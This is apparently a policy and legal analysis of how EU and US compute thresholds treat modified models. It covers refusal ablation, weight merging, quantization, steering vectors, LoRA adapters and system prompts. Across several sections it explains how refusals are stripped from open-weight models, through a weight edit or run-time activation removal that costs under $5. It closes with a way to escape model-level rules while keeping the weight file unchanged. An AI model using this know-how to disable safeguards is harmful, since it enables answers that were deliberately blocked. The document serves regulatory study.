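The figure for ROME includes a new estimate of common keys for every edit. Reusing one estimate would raise the number of edits to about 600 million. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, ROME had almost stopped working after 1,000 consecutive edits, so nobody could reach the criterion this way and still have a working model.

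Some of this arithmetic may not count. For a model without systemic risk, the Commission counts compute that directly contributes to updating the weights, but for a systemic-risk model it generally counts all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The forward passes that locate a refusal direction might fall outside both definitions, since they update no weights and ablation seems to add no capability, but the amounts are too small for this to matter in practice. Storing numbers with fewer bits does not change the count, because the Commission counts every operation equally regardless of precision. For a merged model, the total might also include the compute used to train its parent models.

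The Commission knew about some of these methods, since its guidelines list quantization and merging among the techniques that make it difficult to say where one model ends and another begins. But that passage is about the original provider, whose later changes are all treated as part of the same model's lifecycle. Llama therefore remains the same model in law if Meta quantizes it, whereas the rule for downstream modifiers applies if someone else does. The reasons behind that rule fit fine-tuning much better than arithmetic on the weights.

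### Could a cheap change still be "significant"?

The criterion is only indicative, so failing to meet it should not settle whether a modifier becomes a provider. The Commission also uses the phrase "indicative criterion" for the 10^23 FLOP test of whether a model is general-purpose. There it says that a model can, exceptionally, qualify below that threshold or fail to qualify above it. If the phrase means the same thing in both places, a modifier who used almost no compute could still become a provider.

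The guidelines contain no equivalent sentence about modifiers, and the Commission's two sets of frequently asked questions differ. In the AI Act Service Desk's set, the Commission repeats the test of significant change and again calls one third an indicative criterion. In the set that accompanies the guidelines, it says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. Anyone who ablates a model could read that second answer as an assurance that the Act will not apply to them.

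The stricter wording is probably a simplification. The same page says that the guidelines are non-binding and that each case will need its own assessment, which would make little sense if every case could be settled by a single number. Still, a modifier accused of breaching the Act could cite the stricter wording in their defence.

They could also cite two footnotes in the guidelines, which list the only events that currently oblige someone to notify the Commission of a systemic-risk model. The only listed event that concerns modifications is passing the compute threshold. However, another paragraph requires anyone who becomes the provider of a modified systemic-risk model to notify the Commission. That would include someone who became a provider without passing the threshold, even though the footnotes don't cover this case.

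Law firms have not resolved whether compute thresholds cover refusal ablation. In one example from CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, modest fine-tuning stays well below the one-third compute threshold and does not materially alter the model, so the company has no provider duties for it. In the opposite example, the training crosses the threshold and also materially changes the model's generality or raises concerns about systemic risk. Ablation fits neither example because it uses almost no compute but may greatly change the risk.

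If the Commission applied the broader test, it would have to show a significant change in at least one of the three properties. A significant change in generality is unlikely. Arditi's team found that ablation barely changed scores on a broad test of knowledge, and a single factual edit affects even less.

Capabilities are harder to judge, because the guidelines do not specify whether a model has a capability that it refuses to use. The experiment by Epifantsev and colleagues suggests that refusing models already contain much of the relevant knowledge, so ablation would change what a user can get from the model without changing what it can do. That is probably not a change in capability in the ordinary sense of the word. Severe quantization does change capabilities, but a model that has lost nearly all its ability at 2 bits can no longer perform a wide range of tasks competently. It would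 therefore not be a general-purpose model, and its maker would have no provider duties for it.

This leaves systemic risk, which the AI Act defines as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. An 8-billion-parameter Llama is presumably not one of those models, so it has no systemic risk in the legal sense for ablation to change, however harmful its answers become. The same is probably true of most ablated models in circulation, since the most common repository size in Sokhansanj's count of uncensored models is about that of an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits.

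For a model above 10^25 FLOP, such as the 405-billion-parameter Llama, the Commission could reasonably argue that removing refusals increases systemic risk. The Act's definition covers foreseeable harm to public health and safety, and a model that helps with requests it used to refuse makes some of that harm more likely. The guidelines also list systemic risk separately from capabilities, which suggests that the risk can change even if the capabilities don't.

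An ablated copy of a model could be much more dangerous than the original even if both are classified as posing systemic risk. A modifier could still argue that removing protections does not change a model's risk, based on how the Commission treats adding them. The Commission does not accept a provider's claim that its model poses no systemic risk because of added protections, since it considers that the model still has the risk and the protections only help to manage it. But that position is about whether a model belongs in the category, while the test for modifiers is about how much the model's risk has changed.

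Foreseeability is a better defence. The Commission justifies moving duties to the modifier partly by saying that the original provider could not have foreseen the new risk. But anyone who publishes a large model's weights today can foresee that someone will ablate its refusals, so that risk arguably belongs in the original provider's assessment.

Quantization rounds a model's weights, which can undo unlearning. Someone who only wanted a smaller copy of a systemic-risk model might therefore significantly change its risk without knowing it. The guidelines don't specify whether the modifier has to intend or notice the change.

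In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose a hybrid test that combines a compute threshold with "consequence scanning", a check for risks that the modification introduces or amplifies. The scan, rather than the threshold, could detect ablation. However, their table of the main ways to customise a model, which range from prompts through fine-tuning to distillation, does not include direct arithmetic on the weights.

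### What duties would follow

If the Commission did treat someone who ablated a model as its provider, and the model had no systemic risk, the modifier would have to write technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. A modifier outside the EU would also have to appoint a representative there. The paperwork would only have to cover the modification, not the original training.

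Open-source releases are exempt from both kinds of documentation and from the need for a representative, but not from the copyright policy or the summary of training content. To qualify, the modifier must publish the weights, with information on the model's design and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The licence may not forbid commercial use or require extra permission above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama 3 licence requires such permission, so altered copies of Llama may not qualify.

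The modifier also cannot charge for the model. The Commission counts some less obvious arrangements as charging, such as offering the model only on a website with paid advertisements.

A hobbyist who meets these conditions would need only the copyright policy and the summary, and both would cover only the data used in the modification. For ablation that might be a few hundred prompts, and plain rounding uses no data. The hobbyist would not have to disclose in either document that the model no longer refuses harmful requests. Treating every ablated model as a new model would therefore provide almost no information about safety, while causing many disputes about who is a provider.

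The open-source exemptions do not apply to systemic-risk models. The modifier of such a model would have to notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model (including with adversarial prompts), assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect it against theft. Someone who had removed a model's refusals would find it hard to show that they were reducing its risks unless they restored some protection.

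The Act also applies only to models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not the supplier charges for them. A company that gives away an altered model to attract customers would meet this condition, but a private person who uploads one out of curiosity may not, even if thousands of people download it.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models, order a provider to withdraw a model from the market, and fine it up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has relied mainly on technical talks with companies. It expected the talks to intensify after August 2026 and planned to use its formal powers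 when talks were not enough. This approach suits a few large developers but is harder to imagine with more than a thousand Hugging Face accounts, some of them anonymous. Neither the guidelines nor the two sets of questions and answers give an example of a modifier who became a provider below the compute threshold.

### Thresholds in US law

US legislators have set their thresholds at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure for systemic risk. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 used this number to decide which developers had to report to the federal government. Pistillo and Villalobos noted that the order left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted. If it did not, a developer could have improved a model just under the threshold by fine-tuning it and avoided the reports that a new, larger model would have required. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

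California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, counts the compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. If a company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and later fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10^25, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes it a "frontier model" under the law.

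Counted that way, an ablated copy of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would still be a frontier model, because the total includes the original training. But the duties apply to a "frontier developer", who must have used, or intend to use, that much compute to train the model. The most demanding duties apply only to developers with annual revenues above $500 million. A person who downloads a frontier model and spends a few dollars removing its refusals has not trained it in that sense and is very unlikely to have such revenues. The 405-billion-parameter Llama was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold.

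New York's legislature took a different approach to derivative models by writing a separate rule for distillation. The version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 also used a threshold of 10^26 operations, combined with a compute cost of more than $100 million. Under the distillation rule, a model trained on a frontier model's answers would count as a frontier model if the compute for it cost more than $5 million. Governor Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to California's law.

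A separate rule of this kind can cover a derivative model that took far less compute than its parent. It would still not cover ablation, since Arditi and colleagues estimated that altering a 70-billion-parameter model costs less than $5, which is under a millionth of New York's figure. Only a rule that mentioned such changes directly would cover them. California's earlier bill SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have done this for copies of the largest models.

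### Why keep a threshold that misses so much?

Developers know how much compute a large training run will use before the model exists, because such runs need months of planning and reserved hardware. The AI Act relies on this by requiring providers to notify the Commission as soon as they know that a run will pass 10^25 FLOP, which may be before training begins. Tests of behaviour can be run only after there is a model to test. Their results also depend on the tester's methods, which the Commission admits may be inconsistent at first because the field of outside evaluators is still developing.

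A compute figure is also easy to check. Requiring every modifier to test the model's capabilities would heavily burden thousands of people who make small, harmless changes, and the Commission says this is why it wanted conditions that are simple to check.

Supporters of thresholds also regard them as only a first filter. Citing data from the research organisation Epoch AI, Pistillo and Villalobos report that about 20 models appeared to exceed 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, and that no known model exceeded 10^26. A regulator can examine that many models individually. In the EU, a provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that it is not among the most advanced, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

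Critics doubt that compute tracks danger well enough for this purpose. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher quoted by Pistillo and Villalobos, objects that many techniques greatly improve a model without adding to its training compute, so thresholds don't account for them. Sandra Wachter, a legal scholar they also quote, argues that a fixed threshold encourages providers to stay just below it without making their models less dangerous.

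Pistillo and Villalobos accept much of this criticism but would adjust the thresholds instead of giving them up. They examine four techniques that let a developer get more ability from less training compute.

| Technique | What the developer does | Estimated effect | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | trains a finished model further | about 2% better performance at 14.4% of the original compute | count it above 15% |
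| Model reuse | uses an existing model to help train another, for example by distillation | up to about 10 times less training compute | allow for the saving |
| Model expansion | enlarges a trained model and trains it further | 20% to 76% less training compute | allow for the saving |
| Extra computation at run time | spends more compute on each answer | about 100 times less training compute for 100 to 1,000 times more at run time | count run-time compute |

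The two researchers estimate that a developer could reuse an existing model to match one that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, using only 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half of the EU's threshold. A regulator who allowed for this reduction would multiply the smaller figure by ten and treat the model as above the threshold. They caution that their estimates come from experiments not designed to measure such reductions, so the size of any correction would be open to dispute.

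Corrections of this kind would not help with refusal ablation. A regulator would have to multiply the compute used for the ablation in the earlier table by about 590 million to reach a third of the original training compute, and that factor would have no scientific meaning. The four techniques get more ability from each unit of compute, whereas ablation adds hardly any ability and mainly makes available what the original training had already put into the model.

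Hooker's objection is therefore strongest against rules about modifiers. The compute spent on the original training is a rough guide to how much a model knows, and it stays equally useful after someone removes the refusals. A regulator can use it to decide which open-weight models to examine before release, and can ask that the examination include an ablated copy. Most of the changes described here teach the model nothing new, and the compute a modifier adds is a guide only to how much the modifier has taught it.

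## How should the training compute of a merged model be counted?

Merging raises a question that ablation and rounding do not, because each parent model has already taken a lot of compute to train. Averaging two 8-billion-parameter Llama models takes about 2 × 10^10 operations, but training the second model took 7.2 × 10^23. If that training counts, whoever merges the models has used three times the compute that the one-third criterion requires, and otherwise they fall far short of it.

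### What the Commission counts

In an annex to its guidelines, the European Commission counts training compute in two ways. For models without systemic risk, it counts the compute used directly for weight updates. For models with systemic risk, and for checking whether a model is one, it counts cumulative training compute. Under the cumulative measure, anyone who makes a model by merging or averaging weights should include "the training compute used to train the combined model weights". The same rule covers a developer who starts training from another model's weights, but a developer who distils another model may leave out that model's training compute.

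The merging rule is easy to apply to parents that have no training in common, since their totals simply add up. But useful merges nearly always have a common ancestor, and the Commission does not specify whether the ancestor's training counts once or once per parent. If B is the compute that trained the ancestor, and f₁ to fₙ are the amounts used to fine-tune the n parents, the two totals are:

counted once: B + f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ

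counted per parent: n × B + f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ

The totals differ by (n − 1) × B, which is usually far more than all the fine-tuning put together.

### Two fine-tuned copies of a small Llama

Suppose a developer merges two versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama, each fine-tuned on 1 billion tokens. Fine-tuning each version took 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^9 = 4.8 × 10^19 FLOP. If the shared pre-training counts once, the merged model's total is still about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. If it counts once for each parent, the total is 1.44 × 10^24 FLOP. Both totals are between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, so the merged model is a general-purpose model without systemic risk either way.

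The choice affects whether the developer becomes the model's provider. In the table, one parent counts as the original model and the other as the source of the modification. One third of the original's training compute is 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

| What counts towards the modification | FLOP | Against one third of the original compute |
|---|---|---|
| Merging arithmetic only | about 2 × 10^10 | 1 part in 15 trillion |
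| Also the second parent's fine-tuning | 4.8 × 10^19 | 1 part in 5,000 |
| Also the second parent's pre-training | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3 times as much |

The developer would have to merge in about 5,000 such models to meet the criterion if only the fine-tuning counts, but just one if the pre-training counts too.

### Three members of the DeepSeek family

With larger models, the counting method can affect whether a merge appears to carry systemic risk. DeepSeek trained V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens. That takes 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12), or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

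Suppose someone merges three descendants of DeepSeek-V3-Base: V3-0324 and R1, which TNG combined to make the Chimera, and a later version of R1. Counting the shared pre-training once gives 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. Counting it for each parent gives 9.9 × 10^24, about 1.4 × 10^23 below the threshold. The total would then pass the threshold if each parent's later training had used an average of 1.5% as much compute as the pre-training. With a fourth parent, pre-training alone would exceed it.

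These figures count only active parameters. The Commission's shortcut formula uses the total number of parameters, but it is meant for dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Applying it to DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP for a single parent. The Commission's more general method avoids this overcount because it counts the operations in each pass through the model. The AI Office's consultation draft of April 2025, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, specified active parameters.

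### Once, or once per parent?

The annex's wording gives some support to counting per parent. Each parent's weights took B plus some fine-tuning to train, and the Commission tells the person merging them to include that compute and mentions no deduction for shared training. The draft fit this reading better, because it referred to the compute used to train "the original models". Its example was mixture-of-experts models, and it did not mention merging.

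The final text names merging and averaging, and replaces "the original models" with "the combined model weights". Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the two versions, notes that the instructions on merging are more detailed but does not discuss shared ancestors. The new wording fits either method.

The definition of cumulative compute is a better argument for counting the shared pre-training once. It covers compute "used to train the model", and nobody ran the pre-training twice, so a second count would include operations that never took place. The Commission does require developers to count some wasted work, but only work that their computers performed. If a developer generates 100 samples of private training data and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts.

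Training compute is meant to reflect a model's size and the amount of data it was trained on, which also favours counting shared training once. Averaging two 8-billion-parameter models produces another 8-billion-parameter model, and the parents share almost all their training data. Averaging a model with an exact copy of itself would leave the weights unchanged, but counting per parent would double the model's training compute.

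Counting per parent would produce some results that are hard to defend. A merge of 14 fine-tuned copies of the small Llama would pass 10^25 FLOP, so the AI Act would presume it to be as capable as the most advanced models. But when Hitit and colleagues merged 12 models, the average gain over the base model was only about one percentage point.

The same problem arises at the lower threshold. One of the Commission's examples is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters that took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train, which is below the 10^23 threshold for a general-purpose model. If each parent's training compute were counted in full, a merge of two fine-tuned copies of this model would count as 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP and exceed the threshold, even if it could do no more than its parents.

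Counting each training run once is therefore the better reading, although the text does not require it.

### What compute is "used for the modification"?

The one-third criterion is based on the compute "used for the modification", not the merged model's total. On the narrowest reading, no merge would meet the criterion, because only the merging arithmetic would count, and that is the only computation the person merging the models performs.

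That reading would create a loophole. A company that fine-tunes the small Llama on more than 5 trillion tokens meets the criterion. But it could subtract the original weights from the result, add the difference to a copy of the original, and call this a merge. It would have the same fine-tuned model, and the merge would have taken almost no compute. The fine-tuning therefore has to count, at least when the same company did it. It is less clear whether it should count when someone else did the fine-tuning and published the result.

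The annex does not fully explain how to count training compute for merged models without systemic risk, because its merging rule covers only cumulative compute. The rule is probably a reasonable guide for these models too, since the figure must include inherited training in some form. A developer could argue that the parents' training should be left out because it updated the parents' weights and not those of the merged model. But a merged Llama would then have a training compute of only about 2 × 10^10 FLOP and would fall below the 10^23 FLOP threshold for a general-purpose model, even though it can do much of what its parents can.

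Even so, training can count towards the merged model's total without being part of the modification. The original model already contains the shared pre-training, so the second parent adds only its fine-tuning. The Commission also expects few modifications to meet the criterion at present. If the second parent's pre-training counted, almost every merge of two related models of the same size would meet it, probably including most of the 547 uncensored merges that 10a Labs found. The Commission's expectation is not conclusive evidence, since it may not have had merges in mind when it wrote that passage.

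### Why distillation counts for less

Suppose a developer trains the small Llama on 1 billion tokens of answers from the 405-billion-parameter version. The table shows what counts toward the cumulative total.

| Compute | FLOP | Counted? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training the small Llama | 7.2 × 10^23 | yes |
| Training it on the answers | 4.8 × 10^19 | yes |
| Generating the answers | 8.1 × 10^20 | yes, unless they are publicly accessible |
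| Training the large Llama | 3.8 × 10^25 | no |

If the developer kept only one answer in ten, generating the answers would take ten times as much compute, or 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP, which is still about 1% of the total. The largest figure in the table does not count.

Before the guidelines came out, Pistillo and Villalobos observed that the AI Act did not clarify whether reusing a model counts when the starting model is below the threshold. The Commission now includes the compute used to train reused weights and excludes the compute used to train a distillation teacher, but does not explain why it treats them differently.

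One possible reason is that a merged model contains its parents' trained weights, while a distilled model contains none of its teacher's. Counting the teacher's compute would also be impractical when its answers have spread across the web. The Commission makes a similar point about publicly accessible synthetic data, which may be impossible to tell apart from other public text.

The exclusion still fits poorly with the Commission's general rule of counting all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. A small model could learn more from a much larger teacher than it would gain from being averaged with another model of its own size. Yet if a merged model's count included each parent's training compute, the averaging would add far more to its official training compute.

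### When a provider merges its own models

Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle includes later changes by its own provider, such as merges. If DeepSeek itself merged V3-0324 with R1, the result would remain part of the lifecycle that began with V3's pre-training, and the one-third criterion would not apply.

If DeepSeek made the merge itself, it would still have to track the cumulative compute, but the lifecycle includes only one pre-training run, so DeepSeek would have no reason to count that run twice. It would be odd if TNG had to report nearly twice as much for the same merge.

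The draft was stricter with providers, whose own changes could create a distinct model if those changes used more than a third of the compute threshold for the relevant category. Orrick lists the removal of this rule among the main changes in the final version.

### What the draft would have caught

The draft also set lower limits for other people's modifications. For models without systemic risk, the limit was roughly 3 × 10^21 FLOP, whatever the size of the original. Fine-tuning the small Llama on less than 70 billion tokens would reach that limit, compared with 5 trillion under the final criterion. Even if shared pre-training counted only once, merging in a model whose extra training reached the draft's limit could have made someone a provider.

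Another rule in the draft added the original model's compute to the compute used for the modification. If the sum passed 10^25 FLOP, and the modifier knew or should have known the original figure, the AI Office would have presumed that the modifier was the provider of a systemic-risk model. The AI Office reasoned that the original provider, whose model was below the threshold, would not have had to assess systemic risk.

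An industry response, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, objected that a tiny change to a model just below the threshold could impose these duties on a small company. It also warned that developers might avoid minor safety changes to stay below the threshold. The response did not discuss merging, but the same objection would apply if someone merged a small fine-tuning change into such a model.

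The final guidelines have no such rule for modifiers, which leaves a gap. If a company adds 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training to a model that took 8 × 10^24, the total passes 10^25. But the company does not meet the criterion for becoming the provider, because it added less than a third of the original compute.

### Unknown parents, merges of merges and the 30% margin

Someone who merges models may not be able to find out how much compute went into training them. The industry response pointed out that the draft code of practice expected providers to disclose this figure only to the authorities, not to companies that build on their models.

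The Commission's fixed numbers replace the threshold when nobody can estimate the original model's compute, but they do not supply a compute figure for the second parent. A developer can usually find the number of parameters in the model's files, but not the number of training tokens.

Counting becomes harder when the parents are also merges. If a merged model's count is the sum of its parents' full totals, the count doubles with every round of merging. For example, sixteen fine-tuned copies of the small Llama could be merged in pairs over four rounds to produce one model. The 15 merges would take about 3 × 10^11 operations, but the final model's official compute would be 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP, above the systemic-risk threshold.

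Counting each training run once avoids this, but the developer then needs to know which runs the parents share. Comparing the parents' weights can help identify a common ancestor, though it does not show how much compute the fine-tuning took.

The Commission's 30% error margin makes that gap less serious. For the small Llama, 30% of the pre-training compute is about 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP, enough to fine-tune it on 4.5 trillion tokens. If shared pre-training counts once, a developer can use the ancestor's figure for most merges, ignore the fine-tuning, and stay within the margin. The draft's 5% tolerance would have covered 750 billion tokens, which is still more than most fine-tuning uses.

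The margin is much less helpful if pre-training is counted once for each parent. For the three-parent DeepSeek merge, the estimate would be 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP. With a 30% margin, the actual figure could be anywhere from 6.9 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25, on either side of the threshold. The margin also doesn't let a developer choose between the two methods, because the Commission introduced it for compute that is hard to measure, not for disagreements about what to include. Providers have to document their assumptions, so a developer who merges models can at least state which method they used.

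## Do steering, adapters and system prompts count as changing the model?

Merging, ablation, editing and quantization normally produce a new weights file. People can also change a model's behaviour without changing its weights file, by adding a direction to its activations, loading an adapter beside it, or putting instructions before the user's message. Some of these changes give the same answers as an edited file would, so a law based only on the weights could treat two chatbots differently even if they give the same answers.

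### What each change leaves on disk

A system prompt is text that the model processes with the same weights it uses for everything else. Attention carries information from the prompt to later tokens, which changes the activations for the user's message. Companies that use a closed model through an API can usually write their own system prompt.

Activation steering requires access to the activations, so people normally need to run the model themselves. At a chosen layer, the software replaces each activation x with:

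x′ = x + α × v

Here v is the direction and α sets how strongly to add it. To remove a direction, the software uses the refusal-ablation formula instead.

With an adapter loaded at run time, the software computes the normal output of each matrix the adapter covers, then adds the adapter's output.

The table shows what someone has to store in each case for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using 16-bit numbers.

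| Change | What is stored | Approximate size | Original weight file |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt of 200 words | text | 1 kilobyte | unchanged |
| Steering along one direction | 4,096 numbers | 8 kilobytes | unchanged |
| Smallest LoRA adapter, loaded at run time | 3 million numbers | 6 megabytes | unchanged |
| The same adapter, folded into the weights | a full set of weights | 16 gigabytes | replaced |
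| Refusal ablation of the weights | a full set of weights | 16 gigabytes | replaced |

### The same behaviour with or without a new file

Folding a LoRA adapter into the weights does not change the model's output, because matrix multiplication allows the terms to be regrouped:

Wx + B(Ax) = (W + BA)x

Suppose W has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), so it turns the input (2, 1) into (5, 3). Let A be the row (1, −1) and B the column (0.5, 1). A turns the input into the number 1, and B turns that into (0.5, 1). Adding this to W's output gives (5.5, 4). The folded matrix W + BA has the rows (2.5, 0.5) and (2, 0), and it also turns (2, 1) into (5.5, 4).

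Refusal ablation has the same property. Arditi and colleagues proved that removing the refusal direction r from the activations throughout the model has the same effect as the weight edit, which subtracts r rᵀW from each matrix W. Because r rᵀW is a column multiplied by a row, the edit can also be written as a very small adapter with B = −r and A = rᵀW. In the earlier example, r was (0.6, 0.8), so A is (2, 1.4). Adding BA to W gives the rows (0.8, 0.16) and (−0.6, −0.12), the same ablated matrix as before. The same model without refusals can therefore exist as a full weight file, as the original file with an adapter, or as the original file with a few lines of code that alter its activations.

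The match has limits. Removing r at a single layer is not enough, because later layers can add it back. A fixed change to one matrix cannot reproduce steering that switches on only for certain topics. A bias, which is a constant that a layer adds to its output, can reproduce the effect of adding the same vector to every activation. But Llama's layers have no biases, so someone would have to alter the model's design slightly to store the vector.

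Rounding can also make a folded-in adapter give different results from one loaded separately. In the quantization example, a weight of 0.13 became 0.10 in the 4-bit copy. If an adapter lowers that weight by 0.01 and someone folds the adapter in before rounding, the weight still becomes 0.10, so the adapter has no effect on it. If they round first and load the adapter afterwards, the model uses 0.09.

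No simple formula turns a system prompt into a change to the weights, because the prompt's effect depends on the text that follows it. A developer can fine-tune a model to behave as if it had received the prompt, but the match will only be approximate.

### A test without compute

The AI Act has separate duties for providers of general-purpose AI models and providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. A model is one component of a system, and one of the Act's recitals explains that it needs other components, such as a user interface, to become a system.

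None of the changes in this section would come near the Commission's one-third criterion for modified models. A system prompt takes no training, and finding a steering direction or training a small adapter takes very little compute.

For high-risk systems, Article 3(23) treats a change made once the system is on the market or in use as a "substantial modification" if it meets two conditions. First, the provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. Second, the change either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Neither condition mentions compute or weights. Under Article 25(1)(b), anyone who makes such a change becomes the system's provider, as long as the system remains high-risk.

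Suppose an employer buys a system for screening job applications, and its system prompt tells the model to disregard age. If the employer deletes that instruction and the rankings become biased, this could be a substantial modification even though no weights have changed. Rounding the weights to 8 bits would change nearly all of them, but it probably would not be a substantial modification if the system still met every requirement.

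Article 25(1)(c) covers people who turn an ordinary system into a high-risk one by changing its purpose. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, gives the example of a company that accesses a general-purpose system through an API and uses a prompt template to rank CVs. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system without technically changing the system it licensed. The case is less clear if the company gives all its staff a general assistant and the human resources department uses it to summarise CVs.

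According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), a provider must manage the system's risks, write detailed technical documentation, assess the system's conformity or have it assessed, attach the CE mark and register the system in an EU database. These duties do not apply yet. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* gives the new starting dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws.

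Most of the altered models on Hugging Face fall outside this regime. Someone who uploads an ablated chat model usually hasn't given it a high-risk purpose, so there is no high-risk system to modify. The test without a compute threshold therefore covers a recruiter's prompt but usually not a published model whose refusals have been removed.

### Which changes alter the model?

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to sort these techniques. It considers when a modified model should count as a new one. The study was written for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, but does not represent the Commission's position.

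The paper classifies prompting, scaffolding (software that organises a model's work and gives it tools) and activation steering as system-level techniques that can improve performance without directly modifying the model. It counts fine-tuning, unlearning, pruning (removing some of the weights) and quantization as changes to the model itself. It applies the same reasoning to a chatbot that remembers facts about its user. If the software only adds those facts to the input, only the system has adapted.

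This list puts some of the equivalent changes described above into different categories. Removing the refusal direction from the activations counts as a system-level technique, while removing it from the weights counts as changing the model's parameters, even though the answers are the same. Pacchiardi and colleagues also say that computing a model's output differently is not a change in behaviour if the results are identical. By that principle, converting a steered model into an edited one should make no difference, but it changes how their list classifies the model.

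Adapters raise a similar problem. The study classifies LoRA as fine-tuning, which makes sense because a LoRA adapter gives the same output whether it is loaded separately or merged into the base weights. But the study also classifies prefix tuning as fine-tuning. Prefix tuning trains vectors that the software inserts at particular layers and leaves the base weights unchanged, so it works more like steering than like a new weight file.

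These inconsistencies matter less for the study's main proposal, which is to measure how much behaviour has changed. The study describes its list as non-exhaustive and leaves open how far system-level components should count. The list includes neither merging nor refusal ablation.

In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) tried to define a model before asking whether someone has changed it. They reviewed academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found far more definitions of "AI system" than of "AI model". They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and that a system consists of one or more models, an interface, and the configuration that connects them with any other components.

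Under this definition, a LoRA adapter is part of the model even when it is stored in a separate file, because it contains trained parameters and cannot work alone. Activations are not part of the model because they are temporary results of its calculations. System prompts and the temperature setting, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, are also not part of the model. A filter that screens inputs or outputs may contain trained parameters of its own, so its status is less certain.

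Sun and colleagues do not classify steering vectors, and their definition is awkward to apply because the answer seems to depend on how the vector was found. A refusal direction found by subtracting two averages is stored on disk and used for every input, but it seems to fall outside the model because nobody trained it. The same 4,096 numbers could be part of the model if someone had found them by gradient descent, because they would then be trained parameters. The ablation adapter described above is also untrained, so it too seems to fall outside the model, although the software would load it like any other adapter.

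The table compares the two approaches. Entries marked "probably" are inferences from the general rule, since the authors do not discuss those cases.

| Change | Pacchiardi and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text in a system prompt | system | system |
| Trained prefix vectors | model | probably model |
| LoRA adapter, loaded or folded | model | model |
| Refusal direction removed from activations | system | probably system |
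| Refusal direction removed from weights | probably model | probably model |
| Quantization | model | probably model |

Sun's team does not claim to know when a change is large enough to create a new model. They doubt that compute can settle this, because a small amount of fine-tuning can get around a model's safeguards while much larger updates may do less. They also criticise Hacker and Holweg for dividing modifications into substantial and insubstantial ones, arguing that this only moves the uncertainty to the word "substantial". As Sun's team describes it, the scheme classes system prompts as insubstantial and jailbreaking as substantial, although many jailbreaks are themselves prompts.

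### How much can a prompt or a vector change?

Changes outside the weight file can have very large effects on a model's behavior. Removing the refusal direction at run time is exactly as effective as editing it out of the weights, and adding that direction can make a model refuse almost everything.

Prompts can also affect a model's behavior as much as weight edits do, but less predictably. In the experiments described earlier, a false statement in the prompt usually worked better than a ROME edit. Llama 2's default system prompt undid much of the effect of refusal ablation, but a system prompt did not do so for the ablated Qwen models. None of these experiments compared prompting, steering and fine-tuning on the same model and test, so they don't support a general ranking of the three methods.

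A Chinese case shows that people can be held responsible for a chatbot's behaviour without having changed the model's weights. In September 2025 a court in Shanghai convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a companion app, of producing obscene material for profit. Sun and colleagues report that the app used another company's language model, and that the developers blamed the model's built-in ability to write sexual content. The court focused instead on how they had changed the system prompts, configured the safety constraints and designed the interaction. The developers appealed. The case was decided under Chinese criminal law and has no authority in the EU.

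### Choosing a technique to stay outside a rule

If the law treats two routes to the same behaviour differently, companies have a reason to take the one with fewer duties. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) use the term "avoision" for conduct that follows the letter of a law but defeats its purpose, and so falls between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. They cite estimates that compliance with the AI Act can cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models.

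In one of Yew and colleagues' examples, a company that wants to adapt a high-risk system it uses might choose prompt-tuning over fine-tuning so that it can argue that the modification is not substantial, even if the effect is the same. They present this as a prediction and acknowledge that there was little documentation of such behaviour under the Act when they wrote.

The argument looks weak under Article 3(23), whose wording concerns compliance and purpose, not technique. CERRE's list of changes that could affect a high-risk system's compliance includes revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities, as well as changes to filters and other safeguards. The argument would be much stronger under a rule for models that counted only changes to the weights. A company could host an unmodified copy of Llama, remove the refusal direction while the model runs, and truthfully tell a regulator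 that its weight file is identical to Meta's.

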